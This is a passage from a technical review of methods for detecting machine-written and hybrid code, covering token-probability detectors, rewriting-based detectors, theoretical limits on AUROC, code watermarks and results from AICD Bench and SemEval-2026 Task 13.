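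| Adversarial | 7 | 19 | 2 | 72 |

The detector labelled 72 per cent of the adversarial samples correctly and only 7 per cent as human. But its training data included adversarial samples from the same sources, because The Heap and Swallow Code contain none. The result therefore doesn't show how well it would detect new kinds of adversarial code.

Hybrid code was much harder to label. The detector labelled 58 per cent of it fully machine-written and only 39 per cent hybrid. Most of these errors were on programs from Swallow Code. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes an entry in a competition with the same four labels. Its fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder model reached a macro F1 of 0.69, against 0.48 for a CodeBERT baseline, but it did worst on hybrid code and most often confused hybrid with machine-written code.

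The table can be read as an ordinary detection test by adding its last three columns, so that any label other than "human" counts as a flag. By that measure, the detector flagged 97 per cent of fully machine-written code, 98 per cent of hybrid code and 93 per cent of adversarial code. It also flagged 23 per cent of human code, mostly as hybrid. It usually detected that a model had been involved, but not how. Its error rate was far higher on human code than on code meant to look human.

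Orel and colleagues also tested DroidDetect on samples from the two outside collections. It correctly identified about 99 per cent of the Swallow Code programs as machine-rewritten, and wrongly flagged 4 to 6 per cent of the human code from The Heap. Unfamiliar collections therefore do not always produce the high error rate on human code seen in the four-label test, although the two experiments used different training data and samples.

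### When a person and a model both wrote the code

A hybrid label depends on how someone produced a program, but a detector has only the finished code. Suppose a model rewrites a person's function so thoroughly that the result is exactly what it would have written from a description. The rewritten function is hybrid, but the same code written from the description would be fully machine-written, so no detector can label both correctly.

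When many programs overlap in this way, even the best possible detector makes errors. If 60 of 100 indistinguishable programs are fully machine-written and 40 are hybrid, the most accurate choice is to label all 100 fully machine-written, which misclassifies the 40 hybrids. Better features can help only when the two kinds of program differ.

The boundary between machine-written and hybrid code is also partly a matter of convention, since code with either label can draw on a human design. *CodeMirage* labels code machine-written when the model worked from a summary of a person's program that included its function names. *AICD Bench* applies the hybrid label to code from Swallow Code, where the model received the program itself.

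The hybrid label covers very different mixtures, too. Orel and colleagues created hybrid samples in three ways:

- **Continuation.** They kept the first 10 to 85 per cent of a person's lines, and a model wrote the rest.
- **Gap filling.** They kept the beginning and end, and a model wrote the middle.
- **Rewriting.** A model rewrote the whole program, sometimes with an instruction to make it more efficient.

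A hybrid program may therefore be mostly a person's work or contain none of that person's original lines. DroidDetect tended to do worse when more human code remained (correlation −0.43). In the four-label test, detectors recognised hybrid code mainly by its mixture of styles. A complete rewrite can remove that mixture and may look fully machine-written, which could explain why detectors mislabelled so many Swallow Code programs.

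*HybridCodeAuthorship* (2026) instead works line by line. This suits a program that a person began and a model finished, because each line has one author, but it doesn't resolve the problem for a line that a person wrote and a model then revised.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, address the same problem in prose by defining their classes according to the writing process. The four classes are purely human text, text that a model has lightly polished, text that a model has reorganised, and fully machine-written text. If software then paraphrases a text, it keeps its original label. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, counted human essays as machine-written once GPT-3.5 Turbo had paraphrased them, so the same answer from a detector could be marked correct in one study and wrong in the other.

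A university or company has to make the same choice before it can count a detector's errors. A flag on a student's program that a model has tidied up is correct if the course bans all use of AI, but a false positive if it lets students use a model for corrections.

### How prose detectors compare

The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of three commercial detectors of machine-written prose that were available in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote passages of about 500 words, either from a plain prompt or in imitation of one of 99 authors. The human passages came from the same authors and dated from before 2022.

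| Detector | False positive rate | Recall, plain prompt | Recall, imitation | Recall, imitation of scientific writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 99% | 89% | 76% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 99.7% | 82% | 71% |

In these figures, a verdict of "mixed" authorship counts as a miss. Counting it as a detection would raise recall on imitations to 94 per cent for Pangram and 91 per cent for GPTZero.

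Prose detectors detected imitations far more often than code detectors that had not been trained on them. GPTZero detected 89 per cent of the imitations in prose, but only 10 per cent of the adversarial code in Droid. The comparison is loose because the prose and code came from different generators and GPTZero was probably not the same version in both tests. But DroidDetect, which had been trained on adversarial code, did about as well as the prose detectors. This suggests that the gap comes more from the detectors' training data than from anything about code that makes imitations impossible to detect.

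Paraphrasing also makes detectors that rely on token probabilities less accurate on prose. In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write scientific text and then paraphrase it. The AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.82 to 0.64, and that of their own method fell from 0.93 to 0.82.

### Training on altered code

The obvious remedy is to include altered samples in a detector's training data. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) shows why a remedy is needed, using two machine-written programs that a trained detector, CodeGPTSensor, had correctly identified with 99.99 per cent confidence. After one small edit to each, it labelled them human with at least 99.9 per cent confidence. Two chosen examples can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a small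 edit can reverse a highly confident classification.

DroidDetect's recall of 0.92 is the best evidence that a detector can learn to recognise disguised code from examples. But its training and test samples came from the same kinds of prompt and retrained model, so the result doesn't show that it can recognise a new disguise.

In experiments on prose, Zhao and colleagues added paraphrases by DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, to their detector's training data. The test data also included paraphrases by GPT-5.1, which was not used in training. They report that training on paraphrases made the detector consistently more robust, and that the benefit transferred well between generators. Both models reword a text while keeping its meaning, so the experiment tested the detector on a new paraphraser but not on a new kind of alteration.

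*Auto-SPT* (2025) tested new kinds of alteration directly, but on the related task of clone detection, which means deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The researchers trained CodeBERT on code altered by one set of automatic transformations that preserve what a program does, then tested it on code altered by other sets. Training on an earlier set of transformations helped most against that set and only slightly against the others. Training on stronger versions of the same transformations helped against both the strong and the weak versions, but only slightly against new kinds.

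If code detectors behave the same way, training them on altered samples will mainly protect them against similar alterations. A detector trained on paraphrases could still miss code from a model that has learned to write like a person.

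## Token-probability detectors and the limited freedom of code

Zero-shot detectors are not trained on labelled examples, so unfamiliar alterations and tasks may be less likely to mislead them. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes them as "immune to domain-specific degradation". But researchers developed most of these detectors for prose, where a sentence can usually continue in many ways. Code leaves fewer choices, so a person and a model often write the same token.

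### From token probabilities to a score

The log-probability of a passage x is the sum over its tokens x_j:

log p(x) = Σ log p(x_j | earlier tokens)

The simplest detectors divide this sum by the number of tokens and flag passages with a high average. Others, including GLTR, use each token's rank, which is 1 for the token the model assigns the highest probability, 2 for the next, and so on.

A passage on a familiar subject can score highly whoever wrote it. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, therefore compared each passage with slightly altered versions of itself:

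1. **Perturb.** Hide random two-word spans until 15 per cent of the words are missing, and have a second model, T5, fill the gaps. Repeat this 100 times.
2. **Score.** Calculate the log-probability of the original and of each altered version.
3. **Compare.** Subtract the altered versions' average from the original's score, and divide by their standard deviation.

A model's own text tends to lie near a peak of its probability function, so most changes make the text less probable. Changes to human text can raise or lower its probability, and the average difference is close to zero. DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97 in distinguishing human-written news articles from versions written by five models of up to 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.83 for average log-probability.

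Fast-DetectGPT replaces the altered passages with alternative tokens. At each position it keeps the original text up to that point and considers what else the model could have written next. A single pass through the model gives these predictions for every position, which makes the method about 340 times faster. The score is

(log p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when every token is drawn at random from the model's predictions. Bao and colleagues found typical scores of about 3 for machine-written prose and 0 for human prose.

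Both methods work best when the model that calculates the probabilities also wrote the text. When the generator's probabilities are unavailable, another model must supply them. With such a substitute, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.93 on prose by ChatGPT and GPT-4, and DetectGPT had 0.72.

### One line of Python

Suppose a function receives a list called `items`, and its author has just typed `for` to start a loop. The table gives illustrative predictions for the rest of the line. Entropy is the model's average uncertainty at that position, −Σ p log p, in natural logarithms.

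| Position | Predictions | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Loop variable | `item` 0.60, `i` 0.20, `x` 0.15, `elem` 0.05 | 1.06 |
| Keyword | `in` 0.99, one alternative 0.01 | 0.06 |
| List | `items` 0.90, one alternative 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Punctuation | `:` 0.99, one alternative 0.01 | 0.06 |

A model writes `for item in items:` and a person writes `for x in items:`.

| | `for item in items:` | `for x in items:` |
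|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | −0.16 | −0.51 |
| Fast-DetectGPT score | 0.73 | −0.44 |

The entire difference comes from the loop variable, because the other three tokens add the same amount to both lines. `in` and `:` carry no information about the author but account for 30 per cent of σ², so they dilute the signal from the loop variable. If the person had also written `item`, the lines would be identical and no detector could tell them apart.

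An unusual name also gives less evidence each time it recurs. Once the loop begins with `x`, the model assigns `x` a high probability in the lines below, so the person's later uses of it look as predictable as a model's use of `item`.

### How much of code is predictable

*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) showed that simple statistical models designed for English predict code even better than they predict English. The models used no programming grammar and estimated each token from the few before it.

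Grammar explains only part of code's repetitiveness. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) compared code with English after deleting keywords, operators and punctuation from the code, and their nearest equivalents from the English. The remaining code was even more repetitive. Programmers therefore repeat themselves where the grammar would let them vary. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) suggests that they do this because other programmers, as well as the computer, have to understand the code.

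Ye, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code*, measured the entropy of code tokens with Llama-13B. More than 70 per cent had an entropy below 1, so each was no more uncertain than a choice between two or three equally likely options. The researchers attribute the failure of text detectors on code to these tokens.

Measurements by Shi and colleagues complicate that explanation. The table gives the average log-probability that CodeLlama assigned to each kind of token in its own Python functions and in human-written ones.

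| Kind of token | CodeLlama's code | Human code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | −1.13 | −2.74 | 1.61 |
| Comments | −1.50 | −3.03 | 1.53 |
| Operators | −0.94 | −1.84 | 0.90 |
| Literals, such as numbers | −0.51 | −1.36 | 0.86 |
| Brackets and other symbols | −0.87 | −1.64 | 0.77 |
| Keywords | −1.70 | −2.13 | 0.43 |
| Identifiers | −0.46 | −0.87 | 0.42 |

Keywords are part of the grammar, but they were the least predictable tokens in CodeLlama's code, probably because many of them begin a statement, where the program could continue in several ways. Identifiers were the most predictable, even though programmers can choose them freely, probably because most of them repeat an earlier name. How constrained a token is depends more on its position than on its kind. Even operators and brackets showed a sizeable gap in probability between people's code and CodeLlama's, and people's whitespace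 tokens were typically about a fifth as probable as CodeLlama's.

DetectGPT did worse on code than simpler methods, which forced tokens also can't explain. On Python functions written by six small models, its average AUROC was 0.64, while average log rank, which requires no perturbation, reached 0.77. Shi and colleagues point to the perturbation step, in which a model fills gaps in the code and often introduces a small error, such as the wrong variable. These errors make human code less probable too, but DetectGPT relies on the score of human code staying about the same.

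### Perturbing only the whitespace

DetectCodeGPT, Shi and colleagues' own detector, keeps the comparison with altered copies but changes only the spacing. It makes 50 copies of a program. For each copy it chooses at random between two changes:

- **Spaces.** It selects half of the possible positions and inserts a random number of spaces at each, three on average.
- **Newlines.** It selects half of the lines and inserts a random number of newlines after each, two on average.

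Neither change misuses a variable or requires a second model. The detector then divides the average log rank of the copies by the log rank of the original. Random spacing should raise the log rank of a regularly spaced program proportionally more than that of an irregular one. In an invented example, the log rank rises from 0.3 to 0.6 for a machine-written program, which gives a score of 2.0, and from 0.8 to 1.0 for a human-written one, which gives 1.25.

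The average AUROC was 0.83 across 24 combinations of generator, code collection and temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. The average was 0.91 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.75 at 1.0. The generators had between 1 and 7 billion parameters, which is small for 2024, and the researchers cut every sample to 128 tokens.

In most of these tests, the model that generated the code also calculated the token probabilities. Using a different model to calculate them often weakened detection only slightly. StarCoder had an AUROC of 0.93 on its own code, 0.92 on WizardCoder's and 0.87 on CodeLlama's, though its detection of CodeGen2's code declined more.

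In one published failure, DetectCodeGPT and the two strongest rival methods all labelled a neatly spaced human-written function as machine-written. People who follow a style guide may therefore face a higher false positive rate.

### Rewriting a program and measuring the change

Ye and colleagues avoided comparing token probabilities. Their detector relies on the idea that a model changes machine-written code less than human code when it rewrites it. It works in four steps:

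1. Remove comments and blank lines from the program.
2. Prompt a language model to explain what the program does and then rewrite it. Repeat this up to eight times.
3. Convert the original and each rewritten version to vectors using GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT further trained to recognise similar code.
4. Average the cosine similarity between the original's vector and the others, and flag the program if the average is high.

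In one published example, GPT-3.5 Turbo only merged two lines when it rewrote a machine-written function. When it rewrote a human-written function, it renamed the function and moved the main logic into a new inner function.

The similarity model is trained only on unlabelled code, so the detector still counts as zero-shot. The detector does not need token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

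The tests used Python problems from two benchmarks, with solutions by CodeLlama, StarChat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. With eight rewrites, the rewriting detector's average AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.82, depending on the benchmark and the rewriting model. The best probability-based method reached 0.67. On C++ contest problems, the rewriting detector scored between 0.83 and 0.91.

Another experiment weakens the case against token-based scores. The researchers kept the rewriting step but replaced similarity with a token-based score. On GPT-3.5 Turbo's code, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.51 with the change in average log-probability, but only to 0.76 with the change in log rank. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having a model rewrite the whole program rather than from abandoning token scores.

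### Replications with newer generators

Pordanesh and colleagues tested both detectors on the GitHub functions and contest problems described in section 4. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | Original average | Task set | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectCodeGPT | 0.83 | GitHub functions | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| DetectCodeGPT | 0.83 | Contest problems | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
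| Rewriting detector | About 0.80 | GitHub functions | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting detector | About 0.80 | Contest problems | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.72 |

Every score is below the original average. For DetectCodeGPT, the most likely reason is that the generators were much larger than those in the original tests, which also used functions from CodeSearchNet. Pordanesh and colleagues offer the same explanation.

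The rewriting detector is harder to judge. Its published code was incomplete, so Pordanesh and colleagues wrote the missing parts. They also describe it as truncating a program and rewriting part of it, whereas Ye and colleagues had a model rewrite the whole program. The two studies may not have tested quite the same procedure. Poor tuning is a less likely cause, because the replication tried two rewriting models with 4, 8 and 16 rewrites and kept the best combination.

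The detector's scores on Gemini's code were below 0.5, so on average rewriting changed Gemini's programs slightly more than people's. A GPT model did the rewriting, and Ye and colleagues had found that detection works better when the rewriting model resembles the generator. This similarity can't fully explain the pattern, since the detector did slightly better on Claude's code than on GPT-4o's.

Pordanesh and colleagues also tried Yang and colleagues' earlier adaptation of DetectGPT to code. They could not reproduce its reported AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 on Python and left it out of the main study.

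Adham and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with 17 generators. They tested Fast-DetectGPT, a similar method called Binoculars, and simple scores based on likelihood, rank and entropy. The newer methods reached an AUROC of up to 0.97, and the average was about 0.83 (see section 3). This was not an easy test, since the temperature was usually 0.97 and the researchers matched sample lengths across data sources.

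The two studies are compatible because they tested different detectors and mostly different kinds of generator. Most of Adham and colleagues' generators were open models, which could also calculate the probabilities, and detection generally worked best when the same model wrote the code and calculated its probabilities. Nobody outside the companies can do this with GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude. But Shi and colleagues measured only small losses when one open model scored another's code, which suggests that access alone doesn't explain the gap.

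A method with a good average score can also be unreliable on unfamiliar data. In the two-label test in *AICD Bench*, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.45, while random labels scored 0.46.

### A ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, showed that overlap between human and machine output limits a detector's AUROC. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two. TV is the largest difference, across all possible sets of programs, between the share of machine-written code that falls in a set and the share of human-written code that does. It is 0 if people and models write every program equally often, and 1 if they never write the same one.

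At any threshold, a detector flags some set of programs, so by the definition of TV its recall r can exceed its false positive rate f by at most TV:

r ≤ min(f + TV, 1)

The area under this limit, as f runs from 0 to 1, is the highest possible AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible recall at a false positive rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
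| 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Suppose people starting the loop above choose `item` with probability 0.45, `i` with 0.25, `x` with 0.20 and `elem` with 0.10, and the rest of the line is always the same. The model's probability of choosing `item` is 0.15 higher, and its probability of choosing each other name is lower, so TV is 0.15. Any detector that saw only this line could have an AUROC of at most 0.64.

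The formula can also be turned round, so that a measured AUROC shows how different the two classes must be:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC))

On GPT-4o's GitHub functions, GPTSniffer had an AUROC of 0.99 when its training and test data came from the same set. The total variation distance (TV) between the human and machine classes must therefore be above 0.8 for that collection, apart from sampling error. DetectCodeGPT's AUROC on the same functions was 0.72, far below what this distance allows, so it missed most of the difference between the classes. Some of that difference may have come from shortcuts that would not help on other code.

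Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models improve, making detection harder. Their evidence is that larger models came closer to the data they were imitating, both in small neural networks trained on artificial sequences and across four sizes of GPT-2. Mitchell and colleagues were less convinced, because DetectGPT still worked well on the largest public models they tested. They added that training models for goals other than imitating text, such as human approval, might weaken the link between capability and TV.

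Ye and colleagues found that machine-written programs were harder to detect when they solved the problem than when they failed. This gives some support to pessimism about detection. If the result holds generally, detection will get harder as models make fewer mistakes.

### More code from the same author

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the ceiling for one sample doesn't apply to several. If n samples all come from the same source, independently of each other, the total variation distance between the two possible collections rises towards 1 as n grows. For any TV above 0, enough samples make detection possible. The number required to reach an AUROC of A is at least of the order of

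(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A))

Halving TV therefore roughly quadruples the number of samples required. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) supports the reply and describes the original conclusion as pessimistic because it leaves out the number and length of samples.

Weak evidence can accumulate quickly. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's functions contain some feature, compared with 40 per cent of people's. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2, and a detector that uses only this feature judges a single function correctly 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote is right 85 per cent of the time over 25 independent functions and 98 per cent over 101.

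Longer programs help detectors because each token can add evidence. But a short function may have few informative tokens. If 70 per cent of the tokens in a 128-token function are nearly forced, only about 38 are left, and some of those repeat earlier choices. Lengthening a five-line exercise to get more evidence would change the exercise.

The alternative is to combine several functions. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), another survey, suggests combining short social media posts by one author. The same approach could work for a student's assignments over a term. In the GitHub study by Dauber and colleagues, averaging over fragments by one programmer greatly improved attribution. Combining functions works less well for a repository where people and models both contribute, because the formula assumes that one source wrote everything. Functions in the same file are also unlikely to be independent,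 since they share naming rules and layout. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a separate bound for dependent samples.

Differences between people are a more serious problem for detection. The calculation treats human samples as independent draws from everybody's code, but one student's functions all reflect that student's habits. Suppose a student uses the feature in 60 per cent of functions, as the model does. A detector that sees one function wrongly flags the student 60 per cent of the time. More code raises the detector's confidence, but it also raises this student's risk of a false accusation, to 85 per cent with 25 functions and 98 per cent with 101.

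### Formatting, renaming and normalisation

Much of the evidence about whether a person or a model wrote a piece of code lies in features that can change without affecting what the program does. If everyone's code passes through the same formatter, a tool that rewrites a program's layout to a fixed standard, differences in optional spacing disappear. Those differences are most of what DetectCodeGPT measures. The indentation that Python's grammar requires stays, but it is weak evidence because people and models must both write it.

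Many software projects routinely use a formatter, so this can happen without anyone trying to evade detection. It may affect human authors most, because formatting makes their irregular spacing regular, which could push the score over a threshold set on unformatted code. A model's spacing is often regular already, so recall might change little while the false positive rate rises. The published tests of DetectCodeGPT did not include formatted code, so the size of this effect is unknown. Nirob and colleagues' detector has the same weakness, since its strongest features were mostly whitespace.

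Renaming identifiers can also hide machine-written code from one detector while making another more likely to flag it. Ye and colleagues replaced between 10 and 50 per cent of the identifiers in machine-written programs with generic names. Their detector's performance fell steadily as the share rose, reaching chance at 50 per cent. The rewriting model tended to restore meaningful names, so its version differed more from the altered program, which made the program look human-written. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, single-letter names made Sapling flag more of ChatGPT's code.

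The grammar that makes formatting possible also lets a detector parse each program and convert it to a standard form before scoring it, a step known as normalisation. Programs that differ only in layout then receive the same score. Ye and colleagues used a mild version, removing comments and blank lines. They also suggest having a model restore meaningful names before scoring, though they did not test this.

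Normalisation can make different programs identical but never the reverse, so it can't increase TV or raise the ceiling on AUROC. For example, if a detector replaced every name with a numbered placeholder, `for item in items:` and `for x in items:` would both become `for v1 in v2:`. This would remove the only evidence in the line, which is the choice of name for the loop variable.

Removing layout may still improve a real detector, because few detectors reach the ceiling. In the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, it reduces the divergence between training data and new data if the two differ in layout. The detector may then make more errors on familiar code and fewer on unfamiliar code. Quiring and colleagues' classifiers still identified about nine in ten authors correctly when all the files had the same formatting, which suggests that enough evidence can survive without layout.

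Quiring and colleagues ran rewritten programs on test cases. Researchers can use such tests to discard programs that the rewriting broke, then measure a detector's robustness on thousands of working programs. Tests cover only some inputs, so they can miss changes in behaviour on others. The same tests are just as useful to someone who wants to disguise code without breaking it.

### Watermarks face the same limit

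A watermark is a statistical pattern that a generator adds deliberately. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that it can make TV large even if the model otherwise writes like a person. In a common design, the previous token determines how the vocabulary is randomly split into a "green" list and a "red" list. The generator raises the scores of green tokens before choosing the next token, and the detector checks whether green tokens are unusually common.

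Forced tokens leave little room for a watermark. If the grammar requires a colon and the colon is on the red list, the generator can either write it anyway, which adds nothing to the watermark, or write something else and break the program. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) introduces a method called SWEET that skips these positions. The generator applies the watermark only where the entropy of its prediction exceeds a threshold, and the detector counts only those positions.

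If N is the number of tokens counted, G the number that are green and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list, the evidence for a watermark is

z = (G − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a function has 100 tokens, of which 70 are forced, and γ is 0.5. By chance, 35 of the forced tokens are green. The generator picked green tokens for 24 of the 30 free positions. Counting all 100 tokens gives 59 green tokens and a z of 1.8, which is weak evidence. Counting only the free tokens gives a z of 3.3, which chance would produce in fewer than one in a thousand unmarked functions.

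SWEET improves detection by ignoring uninformative tokens, but it can't create more free ones. With the same share of green tokens, a function with only six free positions would have a z of about 1.5. The detector also has to recalculate the entropy at each position. The published procedure uses the original prompt for this, and a teacher or company checking finished code may not have it. Because the watermark sits where the generator had a choice, renaming variables or deleting comments can remove part of it without changing what the program does.

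## A large benchmark with unfamiliar languages and kinds of software

Fast-DetectGPT scored poorly in the two-class test of *AICD Bench*, but still better than all 15 detectors that the researchers had trained for it. The training data consisted of 500,000 contest-style solutions to algorithmic problems, written in Python, Java and C++. The million test files included more code of that kind, but also research code, general-purpose software and code in five other languages (C, C#, Go, JavaScript and PHP).

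Mostly the same researchers used this design for a public competition, Subtask A of MBZUAI's *SemEval-2026 Task 13*. SemEval is an annual series of language-processing contests, and MBZUAI is a university in Abu Dhabi. The rules banned extra training data and ready-made detectors. Because 81 teams trained on the same data and were tested on the same hidden data, their results help show what makes a detector more robust.

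### New languages and new domains

The benchmark's machine-written code comes from 77 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Qwen3. The table gives macro F1 averaged over the detectors.

| Test files | Mean macro F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domain, familiar language | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Familiar domain, new language | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| New domain, familiar language | 0.20 | 0.08 |
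| New domain, new language | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The mean score fell by a third when the language was new and by two-thirds when the domain was new. Changing both did not lower it further than changing the domain alone. Pordanesh and colleagues had found a similarly large drop between two sets of Python tasks, and this test extends the finding to more languages and many more generators.

Macro F1 depends on the base rate. *AICD Bench* does not give the base rate for each row, so the gaps between rows are only a rough measure of the loss in performance. We can calculate the base rate for the whole test from the scores.

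### Working back from scores to errors

Six of the 15 trained detectors have the same macro F1, 0.1802. All six used measurements of the syntax tree, such as its depth and the number of loops. The scores of six different classifiers are unlikely to match to four decimal places unless they all gave every file the same label.

Suppose a detector flags everything and b is the base rate. Its recall is 1 and its precision is b, so its F1 for machine-written code is 2b/(1 + b). It labels nothing human, so its F1 for human code is 0. The average is

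macro F1 = b/(1 + b)

For a score of 0.1802, b is 0.1802/0.8198, or 0.22. A detector that flags nothing has an F1 of 0 for machine-written code. Its recall for human code is 1 and its precision is 1 − b, which gives

macro F1 = (1 − b)/(2 − b)

With b at 0.22 this is 0.438, which agrees with the benchmark's published score of 0.4383 for labelling every file with the majority class. About 22 per cent of the test files were machine-written, and the six detectors flagged every human file.

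Even a detector that ignores the code and flags files at random can get very different scores, depending on how many it flags. At a base rate of 0.22:

| Share of files flagged at random | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.44 |
| 22% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.46 |
| 75% | 0.36 |
| 87% | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0.18 |

The six neural detectors, including CodeBERT, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, scored between 0.26 and 0.34, though they had been nearly perfect at recognising machine-written code in familiar languages and domains. If a detector flags machine-written code at least as often as human code, it can score that low only by flagging about 78 to 93 per cent of human files as machine-written.

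The trained detector with the highest score, 0.43, was a support vector machine, a simple classifier that used the frequencies of words and short word sequences. *AICD Bench* presents this result as a case of a simple model generalising better than neural ones. But a detector could get the same score by flagging almost nothing, or by flagging about three files in five at random, so the score doesn't show that the classifier had learned anything useful.

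Language models not trained on the task did better. When the researchers prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to label a 5 per cent sample of the files, it scored 0.57 with a bare question and 0.62 with a list of cues to consider. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 0.58 with the bare question and 0.55 with the list. All four scores are above 0.50, the most that random flagging can achieve.

### A high recall that meant little

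The same arithmetic explains a result from the competition. In *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CodeBERT and reached an F1 of 0.99 on the training data. On unfamiliar languages and domains, the model's recall was 0.879 and its precision was 0.221.

To find the false positive rate we need the base rate of the competition's test set. Its organisers released a labelled sample of 1,000 test files, and Khamitov (2026), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Code in Multiple Programming Languages and Domains*, counted 22.3 per cent of them as machine-written, close to the benchmark's 22.0. Rearranging the precision formula from section 1, and using 0.22 for b, gives

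f = r × b/(1 − b) × (1 − P)/P = 0.879 × 0.282 × 3.52 = 0.87

The detector flagged 88 per cent of machine-written files and 87 per cent of human-written ones, so a flag was almost no evidence that a machine had written the file.

The paper's F1 of 0.353 on these files is for machine-written code alone. The corresponding macro F1 is about 0.29, almost the same as the 0.286 that *AICD Bench* reports for CodeBERT.

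### Rules that worked only for contest code

*AICD Bench* used SHAP to estimate how much each token contributed to a detector's verdict, and found that the neural detectors gave too much weight to contest templates such as `#include`, `#define` and `class Solution`. In unfamiliar domains, explanatory words such as "summary" and the comment marker `//` often pushed detectors towards labelling human code as machine-written.

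People rarely explain their contest solutions, because they write them quickly and for a grading program. In the training data, an explanation is therefore good evidence that a model wrote the code. But a detector that learns this pattern will also flag human research code, which often contains long comments.

Length may have had a similar effect. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, found that machine-written files in the competition's training data averaged 1,053 characters and human ones 600. The test files averaged 1,421 characters across both classes, so a detector that treated length as a sign of machine writing would have flagged too many of them. In C++ and Java, the human files were longer, but 91.5 per cent of the training data was Python.

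Even the names in the code may not reliably show whether a person or a model wrote it. The support vector machine associated `answer`, `output` and `result` with models, and `li`, `nums`, `pos` and `cur` with people. *AICD Bench* notes that these names are not specific to any programming language, and suggests that this helped the classifier with new languages. But the difference may be specific to contests, where people use short names to save time. Someone writing software for colleagues to maintain has more reason to call a variable `result`.

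### Human files that every detector flagged

The researchers also found some human-written files that every detector flagged as machine-written, but no machine-written file that every detector missed. They concluded that detectors recognise machine-written code well but struggle with the variety of human code.

The first part of that conclusion doesn't follow. Six of the detectors flagged every file, so if the comparison included them, no machine-written file could have escaped every detector. The human-written files are better evidence, because the more selective detectors had to wrongly flag a file too.

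The paper shows three of these human files. One is a short Python program that reads the name of a contest and a number, then prints "yes" or "no". Another reads its input in a single dense line. The third defines a helper class for comparing strings, with a short docstring, then uses it in a LeetCode-style solution. The researchers found no consistent signs of a language model in such files and suggest that the files don't match the patterns of human-written code in the training data.

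All three are contest-style Python, the most common kind of code in the training set, so programmers can still be falsely accused when they work in a familiar language and domain. The paper attributes two of the errors to programs that were too short to contain enough evidence, which fits section 2's prediction that short programs cause more errors.

### What the base rate does and doesn't explain

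About 52 per cent of the competition's training files were machine-written, compared with about 22 per cent of the test files. Khamitov and others partly attribute the low test scores to this change, but its direct effect on a good detector's scores would be tiny.

In *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026) report that their fine-tuned Qwen3-32B had a recall of 0.992, a false positive rate of 0.004 and a macro F1 of 0.994 on validation data from the same languages and domain as the training data. At a base rate of 0.22, the same error rates would give a macro F1 of 0.993. The model scored 0.760 on the hidden test set, so almost all of the loss came from changes in the code.

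The base rate has a much larger effect on the score of a detector that barely works. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-72B flagged only 3.5 per cent of the machine-written validation files, and its macro F1 was 0.36. On the test set, its macro F1 rose to 0.45. It had probably not improved, because the macro F1 of a detector that flags nothing rises from 0.32 to 0.44 when the base rate falls from 0.52 to 0.22.

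New generators can't be the main cause of the collapse either. Khamitov notes that the test set included code from models absent from the training data, but a new model can't raise the false positive rate at a fixed threshold (see section 1). That rate rose from almost zero to about 80 or 90 per cent for the detectors decoded above, so the human code must have differed in ways that changed their scores.

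### How far a new threshold helps

If unfamiliar human code gets higher scores, a detector with a fixed threshold will flag more of it. Raising the threshold can partly fix this if machine-written files still score higher than human ones overall.

In the clearest case, from *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B scored 0.480 with a threshold of 0.5, and 0.698 when the researchers flagged a file only if the model gave a probability of 1.0. Only the threshold changed, so the model had ranked the files much better than its first score suggested.

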